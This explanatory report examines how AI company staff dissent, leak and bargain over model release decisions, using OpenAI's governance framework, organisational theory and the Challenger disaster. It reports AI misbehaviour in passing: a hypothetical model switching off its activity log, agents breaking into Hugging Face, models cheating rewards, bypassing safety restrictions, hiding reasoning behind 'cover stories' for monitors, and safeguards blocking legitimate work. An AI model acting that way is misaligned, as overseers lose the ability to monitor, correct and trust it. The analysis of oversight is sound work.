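# Internal dissent, leaks and bureaucratic conflict over AI deployment decisions

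## Who decides on an AI release, and what staff can do if they disagree

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). No public authority in the United States or Britain has to approve such a model before it goes on sale. The company that trained it also tests it, judges the results and decides whether to release it. Staff often disagree about these decisions. A researcher may find a test result alarming while her manager thinks it is noise, or both may find it alarming while the chief executive wants to go ahead anyway. Most of these disagreements probably stay inside the company. A few have led to resignations, dismissals, newspaper stories and, in November 2023, the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive.

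The disputed decision is usually about deployment, which means making an AI system available to the public, selected customers or the company's own staff.

### From training run to release

Training a model takes weeks or months of computation. In the later phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and gets a reward signal when it succeeds. During training, testers check whether versions of the model could help a novice make a pathogen, can break into well-defended computers, or do things nobody asked for. Reviewers compare the results with the company's safety framework, its written policy on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards before development or release continues. Executives then decide whether to release the model, and the board of directors oversees the executives.

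An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who does what at each of these steps. Testers run automated evaluations on every model the framework covers and compile a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. This group of leaders from across the company judges whether the model has crossed a threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" threshold could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and it needs sufficient safeguards before release. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at "Critical" could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and it needs safeguards while it is still in development. A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the planned protections and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend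 deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose others.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". Only the board can overrule the CEO, and it may reverse decisions "where necessary". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

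That board's independence from the company's commercial aims is also disputed. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the for-profit company. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, counts eleven Foundation directors, all but two of whom also sit on the for-profit's board, and calls this a structural conflict of interest. One of the two exceptions is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and serves on the committee, which has the power to review the CEO's decisions. He is himself a kind of dissenter. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level.

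The appendix dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still using it in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to the same appendix. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that a new version was in preparation. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used the existing thresholds to designate Astra the company's first Critical model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The post says that determinations "may be reviewed" by the advisory group, which is looser than the 2025 text. The difference could reflect a change of practice or just loose drafting in a blog post.

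Employees acting in good faith can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even when they read the same logs and the same definition. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI's guideline for a Critical model is to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One expert quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) thought that, on a plain reading, the models had reached Critical, but Fortune also reported that the phrase about severity levels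 left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer the question and pointed to a review under the Safety and Security Committee.

Google DeepMind relies on a Responsibility and Safety Council of senior experts and a separate AGI Safety Council for extreme risks, according to *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks and found that only Anthropic's described in detail a post resembling an executive risk officer. The frameworks often left unclear who held the final decision or a veto. The companies hedged their largest promises, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues allow that this discretion may be pragmatic while the science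 is so uncertain. It also means that a worried employee often has no firm rule to point to.

### Use inside the company

Internal deployment is the use of a system inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Staff have good reasons to fight over it, even though no customer is exposed.

A faulty model that writes research code or training data inside an AI company could introduce flaws into that code or corrupt the next model. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count a model as internally deployed whenever staff use it for such "privileged tasks", even if outsiders can buy the same model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, restrict the term to systems that only the developer can use, and they expect companies to keep more and more of their best systems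 for themselves.

Once a model is public, customers and independent researchers find its faults, but when it runs only inside the company, staff are nearly the only people who can notice a problem. California's law SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the state quarterly summaries, and the European Union's code of practice calls for information on how a developer uses its model. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what developers should disclose about these internal deployments.

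OpenAI's framework partly covers this. It applies to agents that only staff use if those agents substantially advance the frontier of capability, and it requires protection against a model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment" if the model is rated High in cybersecurity. Staff could disagree about what counts as large-scale. Disputes may also be moving to an even earlier stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, staff could object to a model long before anyone proposed using it.

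### Four recipients for one test result

In a hypothetical case, a tester finds that a model switched off its own activity log in 4 of 50 trial runs. The release is planned for nine days later, and she thinks it should be delayed.

If she sends the result to her manager and objects to the date, that is internal dissent, which means an objection to a decision made by staff or executives to people inside the organisation. Sending it to a board member is also internal dissent, since directors belong to the organisation, but she has then bypassed several levels of management to reach someone who can help overrule the CEO. Both messages may also be whistleblowing, which means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. In everyday usage, people usually reserve that word for those who go outside.

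Suppose she writes to a regulator instead. Anyone would call that whistleblowing. If the company has not approved it, it is also literally a leak, since she is disclosing non-public information to outsiders without authorisation. The word people choose often shows which side they are on. Whether the law protects her is a separate question. If she sends the result to a reporter, that is a leak, and the reporter can publish it but has no power to stop the release.

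An authorised disclosure is non-public information that leaders give to the press, often anonymously, for their own purposes. An example would be the company's head of communications giving the same reporter the same figure, with the CEO's approval, to prepare the public for a delay. Both articles might cite "a person familiar with the matter", leaving readers no way to tell which disclosure was authorised.

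It is harder to say whether contact with a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that examines a company's models or safety practices, counts as a leak. An employee who briefs an evaluator as part of her job is not leaking, but she may be if she shares more than her job allows. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had agreed to give four evaluators deep access to its internal systems. The month before, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a signed letter to the company's oversight bodies, they maintain that they never dealt with outside parties beyond the mandates of their jobs. They write that Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for the research group METR in the Hugging Face investigation, while OpenAI was still developing its policies "in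 real time". This is the researchers' own account, and the event is contested.

Retaliation is punishing someone for raising a concern, for example by dismissal, demotion or loss of equity. A chilling effect occurs when people who haven't been punished stay silent because they fear they could be. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues complain mainly of a chilling effect, writing that the firings have left former colleagues afraid to speak.

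### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard list of a worried employee's choices comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which describes how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can try to change things by complaining, arguing and organising (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work. At an AI company, exit means resigning, with or without a public explanation. Voice ranges from a remark in a meeting to a petition, a report to a regulator or a leak. A loyal employee stays and either keeps arguing or says nothing and trusts that things will improve.

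Hirschman was interested in how exit and voice interact. Voice gets much of its force from the threat of exit, because a manager listens more closely to a researcher who could soon be working for a competitor. But when leaving is too easy, voice weakens, because the people who care most about quality, and would have argued best, tend to leave first. A company that loses its most worried staff will have less internal disagreement but face the same risk.

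Exit also doesn't protect the person who leaves when the harm is public. A customer who changes bakeries no longer eats the bad bread, but a researcher who resigns because she thinks a model could cause a catastrophe is just as exposed to it as before, and has lost her influence inside the company. Hirschman saw that this gives people a reason to stay, perhaps for too long, and gives those who leave a reason to keep fighting from outside. Drawing on Washington during the Vietnam War, he also described how colleagues can come to treat a doubter who stays as the official dissenter, and discount his objections because they are predictable. The same could easily happen to a safety team.

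Pay and exit agreements at AI companies can distort these choices. Much of employees' pay comes as equity that vests over several years, and those who leave or are dismissed normally forfeit the unvested part. If the company's value has risen steeply, that part can be worth far more than a salary, which makes exit expensive, along with any kind of voice that might get someone fired. OpenAI also used to ask departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid current or former employees to criticise the company.

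Secrecy is another distortion, because the facts that matter for safety are often the ones competitors most want. One example is a model design that reduces monitorability, which is how well humans can detect what a model is doing, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes out. Such a design is both a safety problem and a trade secret. When the news site The Information published an article about supposed designs of this kind at OpenAI, the three dismissed researchers denied being its source. Korbak and colleagues add that the article undermined their own efforts to get several companies to accept limits on such designs.

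There is little binding law, and much of it relies on the companies' own documents. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody is yet sure what counts as a violation. An employee who thinks a release is reckless can seldom name a statute that it breaks, though she can point to a policy that the company wrote, interprets and may revise. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions of their policies without clear justification.

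Finally, many of these people joined for a cause. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Korbak and colleagues write that this mission "has been central to our lives", and they close by urging their former coworkers to keep holding OpenAI to it. In Hirschman's terms, this is strong loyalty, but to the mission and not necessarily to management. An employee who thinks this way can see defying an executive as loyal.

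### How much weight each kind of evidence bears

Outsiders learn about these disputes from a few kinds of source, and they deserve unequal trust.

Sworn testimony and internal documents that come out in court are the strongest evidence, because witnesses risk a perjury charge and old emails were not written for the public. A complaint that opens a lawsuit is much weaker, since it contains what one side hopes to prove, and its claims are only allegations until a court rules on them. ITPro reported that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety.

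Signed letters come next, because the signatories saw at least some of the events, put their names to their account, and know that former colleagues can contradict them. They also have reputations to defend. The letter from the three researchers is good evidence of what they did and believed, but poor evidence of why OpenAI dismissed them.

A company's published policy is excellent evidence of its rules but weak evidence that anyone follows them, a limitation that Stelling and colleagues acknowledge in their own scoring. A company's comments to the press are most credible when they go against its interests. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that its researchers had voiced, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, conceded that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Even this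 admission partly flatters OpenAI, since it presents the review process as working.

Anonymous reporting is weakest when it rests on one unnamed person. It is much stronger when several independent sources agree, when the reporter has seen documents, or when the company later confirms the story. The company does not always confirm it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both could be partly right if people moved to other teams and the name stayed. Without a document or a named witness, an outsider can say only that the newspaper reported the change and the company denied it.

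All of these sources are bound to overrepresent failures of internal dissent, because quiet successes go unreported. If the tester in the invented case persuades her manager, and the engineers fix the model and ship it two weeks late, there will be no lawsuit, letter or article. Nobody outside the companies knows how large this bias is.

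## Why safety staff and executives judge the same release differently

The tester in the invented case wanted to delay a release because the model had switched off its activity log in 4 of 50 trial runs. A chief executive could read the same result and approve the release without being careless or dishonest. The two may disagree about how likely harm is, how bad it would be, or what a delay would achieve.

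### A decision rule for release

Let B be the benefit of releasing now instead of waiting, p the probability that the release causes serious harm, and L the size of that harm, in the same units as B. Someone who wants the best outcome on average should release if B is larger than p × L, or equivalently if p is below B ÷ L.

If B is 1 and L is 50, the harm would be fifty times as bad as the delay, and the threshold is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. A researcher who estimates p at 4% expects a gain of 1 and a harm of 2 from the release, so she would wait. An executive who estimates p at 1% expects the same gain but a harm of 0.5, so he would release.

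More testing can settle this dispute. Suppose the researcher and the executive both accept an 8% chance (4 runs in 50) that the released model disables its log when it matters. The researcher thinks half of those episodes would end in serious harm, so she puts the chance of serious harm at 4%. The executive thinks one in eight would, so he puts it at 1%. Engineers can disable the log on purpose and measure how often a second monitor still catches the model. One of the two will probably have to revise their estimate after seeing the result.

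Now suppose they agree that p is 3%. The researcher still sets L at 50, expects a loss of 1.5 and wants to wait. The executive sets L at 20, perhaps because he gives less weight to harm to people outside the company. His threshold rises to 5%, his expected loss is 0.6, and he wants to release. Ten thousand more trials could make them certain of the 3%, but they would still disagree about how much a catastrophe matters compared with a delay, which no test can measure. At OpenAI, the decision follows the chief executive's L unless the board steps in.

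Tests often fail to settle p, the chance of a catastrophe, either. Testers have to infer it from milder misbehaviour, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it. When the evidence is ambiguous, the decision depends heavily on which side has to prove its case. In 1986, engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger found that they were expected to prove it was unsafe.

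Executives' public statements don't suggest that they have a lower p than safety staff. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. His chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, and Elon Musk had put it at 20%, according to Холод's *СМИ* (2025), a Russian-language summary of reporting by the news site Axios. These are guesses about AI as a whole, so they don't give a p for any single release. Still, if the chief executive is about as worried as the head of a safety team, their disagreements probably come from something other than a difference in p.

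### Bargaining between offices

One possible reason is that safety staff and executives hold different jobs. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), the political scientist Graham Allison gave three explanations for why the United States answered the Soviet missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade. In the first, the government acts like one person weighing benefits and drawbacks. In the second, large organisations follow their existing routines. In the third, his bureaucratic politics model, officials with different jobs and unequal power bargain with each other and may reach a decision that none of them would have picked alone.

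The model's slogan is "where you stand depends on where you sit". An official's post determines which part of a problem he sees and what he gets credit or blame for. His influence on the outcome depends on his formal authority, his expertise, his skill at using both, and how strong others think he is.

The model is easy to apply to an AI company, although the analysis here is based on what each job is for, not on bonus contracts. A safety tester who approves an AI system that later hurts people has her name on the report. If she holds back a harmless one, hardly anyone will ever find out it was harmless. She therefore has an incentive to be cautious.

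Product managers hear from customers, who complain when a model refuses to help. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that Anthropic updated two models in September 2026 after such complaints and promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. An intervention means that a safeguard routes the user to a more restricted answer. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its new model Astra might mistakenly stop legitimate work. Product managers see these false alarms as harmful to the product, while testers may accept them as necessary for catching dangerous requests.

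Security staff are held responsible for break-ins and stolen models, which gives them a reason to go slowly on a release. But they also have a reason to support it, because a model that finds software flaws is useful to defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic refused to release Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking skills, and the head of the company's red team (staff who attack its own models to find weaknesses) said the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

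Lawyers face a similar split. The company could be fined for breaking its own safety framework, which is a reason for caution, but competition law makes it risky to coordinate that caution with rivals. Two people told The Irish Times that companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed with each other to pause (*‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

Finance staff have to keep investors willing to fund enormous computing bills. Some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, while another found them credible, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Anthropic has since gone public, so its finance team must now also consider its daily share price.

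Allison's model fits the product and finance teams fairly well, but it fits senior leaders less well. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is in charge of making its models more capable, yet he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he and Amodei signed a staff letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow AI development. Executives in similar posts also reach different conclusions. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The companies were judging different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

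People who already worry about catastrophe apply for safety jobs, and people who like shipping products go into product roles, so even a perfect match between job and opinion wouldn't show that the job produced the opinion. Safety researchers also hold equity like everyone else, which gives them the same financial interest in a release as their colleagues in sales.

Political scientists have also criticized the model. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of all three explanations and concluded that they needed substantial reformulation. The objection that matters most for AI companies is that Allison understates the power of the person in charge. Stephen Krasner argued in 1972 that a president has more power than the other players because he appoints most of them, decides which of them to listen to, and can take over any issue he cares about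 enough.

This objection is even stronger for a company like OpenAI, whose leadership has the final say and also picks its own safety advisers. A chief executive can also dismiss an opponent much more easily than a president can remove a senator or a popular general. These powers leave the company's leaders with little formal need to bargain.

But the chief executive needs the researchers, and the best ones are scarce. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that a small elite receive pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, some with favourable vesting schedules, so they lose much less money by leaving than ordinary staff do. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had publicly criticised. Employees also told Curi that they had helped push the company from resisting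 regulation towards working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but told her that what "ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology".

Both accounts could be true. Either way, Curi's examples are about donations and legislation, where a company loses less by giving in than it would by holding back its best product. The examples show that elite researchers have some power over the chief executive, but not that these researchers can stop a release.

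### What employees told Axios in November 2026

The most detailed report on this disagreement is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which Axios published on 24 November. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies told Mills that both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely.

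The sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that a more capable model gets better during reinforcement learning at earning its rewards by cheating, which can include bypassing its safety restrictions. The second is that models are becoming harder to monitor, since the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the human monitors. If that's right, the evidence that the researcher and the executive need to settle their dispute about p is becoming less reliable.

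Staff disagree about the remedy. Some think researchers can fix the problem. Others would keep the strongest models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through particular products, such as tools for science or mathematics. A third group wants the companies to stop training new models.

Limited access is attractive partly because people who disagree about L can both accept it. The researcher and executive in the earlier example agreed that p was 3% but set L at 50 and 20. If a release to a few vetted customers brings a benefit of only 0.4 but cuts p to 0.5%, the researcher expects a loss of 0.25 and the executive a loss of 0.1, so both expect a net gain. The executive would slightly prefer a full release (a net gain of 0.4 against 0.3), but might accept the limited one to keep the researcher's support. Allison's model predicts bargains of this kind. The 0.5% is a weak point,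 since Business Today, summarising the Axios report, notes researchers' warning that internal testing and use carry risks too.

Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that they would choose profit over safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to delays in the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. IBTimes UK observed in *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* that no executive in the story answers the specific charge about profit. Anthropic's statement comes close to an answer, though it is only a promise. OpenAI could point to its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra that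 autumn.

Two dozen sources are good evidence that the argument is real and that each position has supporters, but not of how common each position is. The two companies employ thousands of people, and those who talk to a reporter about safety are likely to be the worried ones. Some of Mills's sources work outside the companies, and she doesn't say how many people took each side, so readers can't tell from the article whether 3% or 40% of staff want to stop training.

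A survey of a representative sample of staff could answer this, but nobody seems to have published one. The nearest thing is the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. Its signatories volunteered, so it doesn't show the views of colleagues who didn't sign. Signing also commits people to fairly little. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories ask the US government to help prepare ways of slowing down later, and someone who opposes any slowdown now could sign in good conscience. An early copy of the list, saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. They may have been afraid, or just disliked publicity.

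For *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked national security professionals to compare the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe with the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership. For 61% of them, the probability was at or above the threshold. Asking staff at OpenAI and Anthropic the same two questions would show how much of their disagreement is about the probability and how much is about the threshold.

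### The case for releasing

The simple rule assumed that waiting removes the risk. Executives often dispute this, and their best-known argument is about competition. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the world will face most of the danger anyway, so a company that waits gives up the benefit of release while barely reducing the risk.

In this example, two companies each have B = 1 and L = 50. The chance of serious harm is 2.5% if only one releases and 3% if both do. Each company cares about the harm no matter whose model causes it. The table shows the first company's benefit minus the expected harm.

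| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 0 | −1.25 |
| Company releases | −0.25 | −0.50 |

The company does best to wait if its rival waits and to release if its rival releases, since in that case its own model adds only half a percentage point of risk. Both companies would rather both wait, but neither will wait unless it trusts the other to do the same. This is why the same executive can sign a letter about slowing down and approve a release a month later.

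Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to see the situation roughly this way. He told staff in September 2026 that the company could slow its development, perhaps together with other labs, but that some might not agree, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment. One lab's refusal is enough to undo the arrangement, and some of the labs that might refuse are Chinese companies that publish their models for anyone to download.

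The argument works only if the rival has a comparable model and would release it. According to Mills, the disputed models are far ahead of anything on the market, so customers may have no equivalent to switch to for a while. Each company can also cite the others as its excuse, which makes the prediction that everyone will release partly self-fulfilling. An executive who relies on this argument should be able to name the rival and say roughly when it would release its model.

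Delay also hurts users. A researcher who could have used the model to check a proof has to wait, and so does a hospital that wants to find security flaws in its software before criminals do. These losses rarely make the news, so safety staff may undercount them. Still, users seem willing to accept them. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) found that 72% of Americans supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each release could be evaluated more carefully, as did 78% of those who use AI most often. But a delay is easier to support in a survey when the question doesn't mention what people would have to give up.

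Executives also argue that companies learn about some faults only after release, because testers can't imagine everything that millions of people will try. They would rather find those faults in a weak model than in a strong one. OpenAI took a version of this approach with GPT-2 in 2019. It first withheld the full model as too dangerous, which some researchers thought wise and others mocked, as The Decoder recounts in *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. It then released larger versions in steps and published the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic also learned from its customers that its safeguards blocked too many harmless requests.

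What a company learns from a release adds to B in the formula. This argument is strong when mistakes are small, visible and reversible, but weak when a single failure could be catastrophic, because the company would learn too late to prevent the harm. It also supports releasing to a few customers first, which is closer to what many safety staff want than to a full launch.

Finally, keeping a model internal does not make it safe, as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills. Unreleased models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. In August 2026, Anthropic said its staff "heavily" used an unreleased system called Model 2 for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that it had no plans to release it (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). If a company withholds a model from customers but uses it to write its successor's code, p may fall by much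 less than the researcher hopes.

If a model is dangerous as soon as it exists, withholding it adds little safety. An executive can therefore argue for release, since outside users would at least find some of the model's faults. Employees who want to stop training start from the same premise but conclude that the time to object is before the training run, because by the release date it is too late.

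## How warnings are weakened before they reach the decision-maker

Executives can weigh an objection only if it reaches them. The tester who caught a model switching off its activity log had nine days left before the release. Several people probably stand between her and the chief executive, and any of them can weaken or stop the warning.

A tester who finds a serious problem may never report it, because she expects trouble or assumes that somebody senior already knows. If she does, her manager may soften the warning. "The model disables its own monitoring and we should delay" could become "we saw some logging irregularities, which the team is investigating". Both sentences are true, but only the first would make an executive stop and ask questions. Someone more senior, who thinks testers should report results and leave the release decision to others, may pass on her numbers without her recommendation.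 Or the warning may arrive complete, but only after the company has briefed journalists and promised the model to customers.

Even if no one lies and everyone has a decent reason for what they did, the chief executive can still approve a release that he would have stopped if the original warning had reached him.

### Why employees keep quiet

*Organizational Silence* (2000), by the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, is the standard account of why many employees can know about a problem while hardly anyone raises it with management. The paper argues that the silence starts with managers, who dislike negative feedback and often believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. They therefore centralise decisions, create few ways to send criticism upward and react badly when it comes. Employees conclude that speaking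 up is pointless or dangerous. They also talk to each other, so one person's bad experience can silence colleagues who have never spoken up.

That paper was theoretical, but in 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees. Of these, 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common fear was being seen as troublemakers. But a single occasion in a whole career was enough to be counted in the 85%, and 40 interviews are too few to establish how common the problem is.

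AI companies fit the theory only partly, because their leaders and many of their staff say openly that the technology could be catastrophic. But an employee who readily discusses human extinction may still hesitate to tell her manager that his launch should be delayed.

Employees also have less reason to raise a concern when they have seen earlier ones lead to nothing. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had taken worries about the theft of its technology to top leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some staff came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, which carried the story in November 2026. OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the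 programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". The staff's warnings were about espionage and theft rather than the release of a model.

### The night before the Challenger launch

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the best-documented case of a lost warning. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. Engineers had designed the joints so that the gas would not damage the rings, but it damaged one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981.

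The engineers analysed the damage and decided that the joint still had a safety margin, so the shuttle kept flying. Later flights caused more damage, but the shuttle came home each time. Damage that would have alarmed everyone in 1980 had become an acceptable risk by 1985. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a departure from the original standard because nothing terrible has happened yet. Each decision was small, and the engineers and managers followed the rules and documented their reasons.

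On the evening of 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch of the space shuttle Challenger was below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings in the booster joints seal too slowly. In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol recommended against launching unless the rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, their temperature on the coldest flight so far. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, disputed the evidence because a ring had also leaked on a warm day, and asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April.

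Thiokol's team left the call to confer in private. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Then a senior executive, Jerald Mason, said it was time for a management decision and told the vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without the engineers. After about half an hour, Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended the launch. The next morning, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

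The NASA officials with the final say had not heard about the argument. Mulloy considered it resolved at his own level, so he didn't pass it up. The presidential commission that investigated the accident thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way specialisation, hierarchy and summary paperwork can keep people from knowing what their colleagues know, even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

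The engineers also made a weaker case than the data supported. They had prepared their charts in a few hours and concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which made temperature look irrelevant. The commission later added the undamaged flights. Rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

People still disagree about how much to blame the managers for the Challenger launch. Vaughan rejected the popular view that they knowingly risked the crew's lives. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the launch recommendation. He put more weight on pressure from NASA and on what individual managers did. The dispute matters for prevention because, if Vaughan is right, a company could replace every manager in the chain with a more conscientious one and the next warning could still fail to reach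 the decision-maker.

An AI company could normalise a fault in the same way. Suppose the previous model switched off its log in 1 of 50 runs, the company released it and nothing happened. The tester's 4 in 50 would then look like a known issue that had got slightly worse. Organisations can also change how they measure a risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test, found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and then changed core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

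### What an executive can infer from silence

Suppose that 10% of planned releases have a serious problem. Reviewers flag 90% of the releases with a problem and mistakenly flag 10% of the sound ones. If an executive hears no objection to a release, how likely is it to have a serious problem?

The answer depends on how many flags get through. The table covers 1,000 releases, of which 100 have a serious problem and 900 are sound.

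| | Every flag arrives | 40% of flags arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Serious problem, executive warned | 90 | 36 |
| Serious problem, executive hears nothing | 10 | 64 |
| Sound release, executive warned | 90 | 36 |
| Sound release, executive hears nothing | 810 | 864 |
| Chance of a serious problem when he hears nothing | 10 ÷ 820 = 1.2% | 64 ÷ 928 = 6.9% |

If every flag reaches the executive, hearing none should lower his estimate of the risk from 10% to 1.2%. If managers stop 60% of the flags, his estimate should fall only to 6.9%. An executive who doesn't know that managers are stopping flags will still put the risk at 1.2%. With the 2% threshold from the earlier release example, he would approve the release, although the true risk is more than three times his limit.

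He couldn't discover the mistake by checking whether the warnings he gets are accurate, because half of them are right in both columns (90 of 180, and 36 of 72). He could notice that he gets too few only if he knew how many to expect. At twelve releases a year, he would get about two warnings a year without the filter and about one with it, so it would take him years to tell the difference.

A 40% pass rate also doesn't require anyone to behave outrageously. If warnings have to get past three managers and each forwards three-quarters of those he receives, only 42% will reach the decision-maker, even though every manager passes on most of what he hears.

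This example assumes that managers stop correct and mistaken warnings equally often, which is unfair to them because part of their job is to catch false alarms. If managers forwarded 90% of the correct warnings and only 20% of the mistaken ones, the executive would get 99 warnings per thousand releases, and 81 of them would be correct. When the executive received no warning, the risk would be 2.1%, which isn't much worse than with no filter at all. But a manager with a deadline has the most to lose from warnings that would stop a launch, so real managers could just as easily stop correct warnings more often than mistaken ones. Nobody has published figures that would show which happens at AI companies.

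### Google's Bard in March 2023

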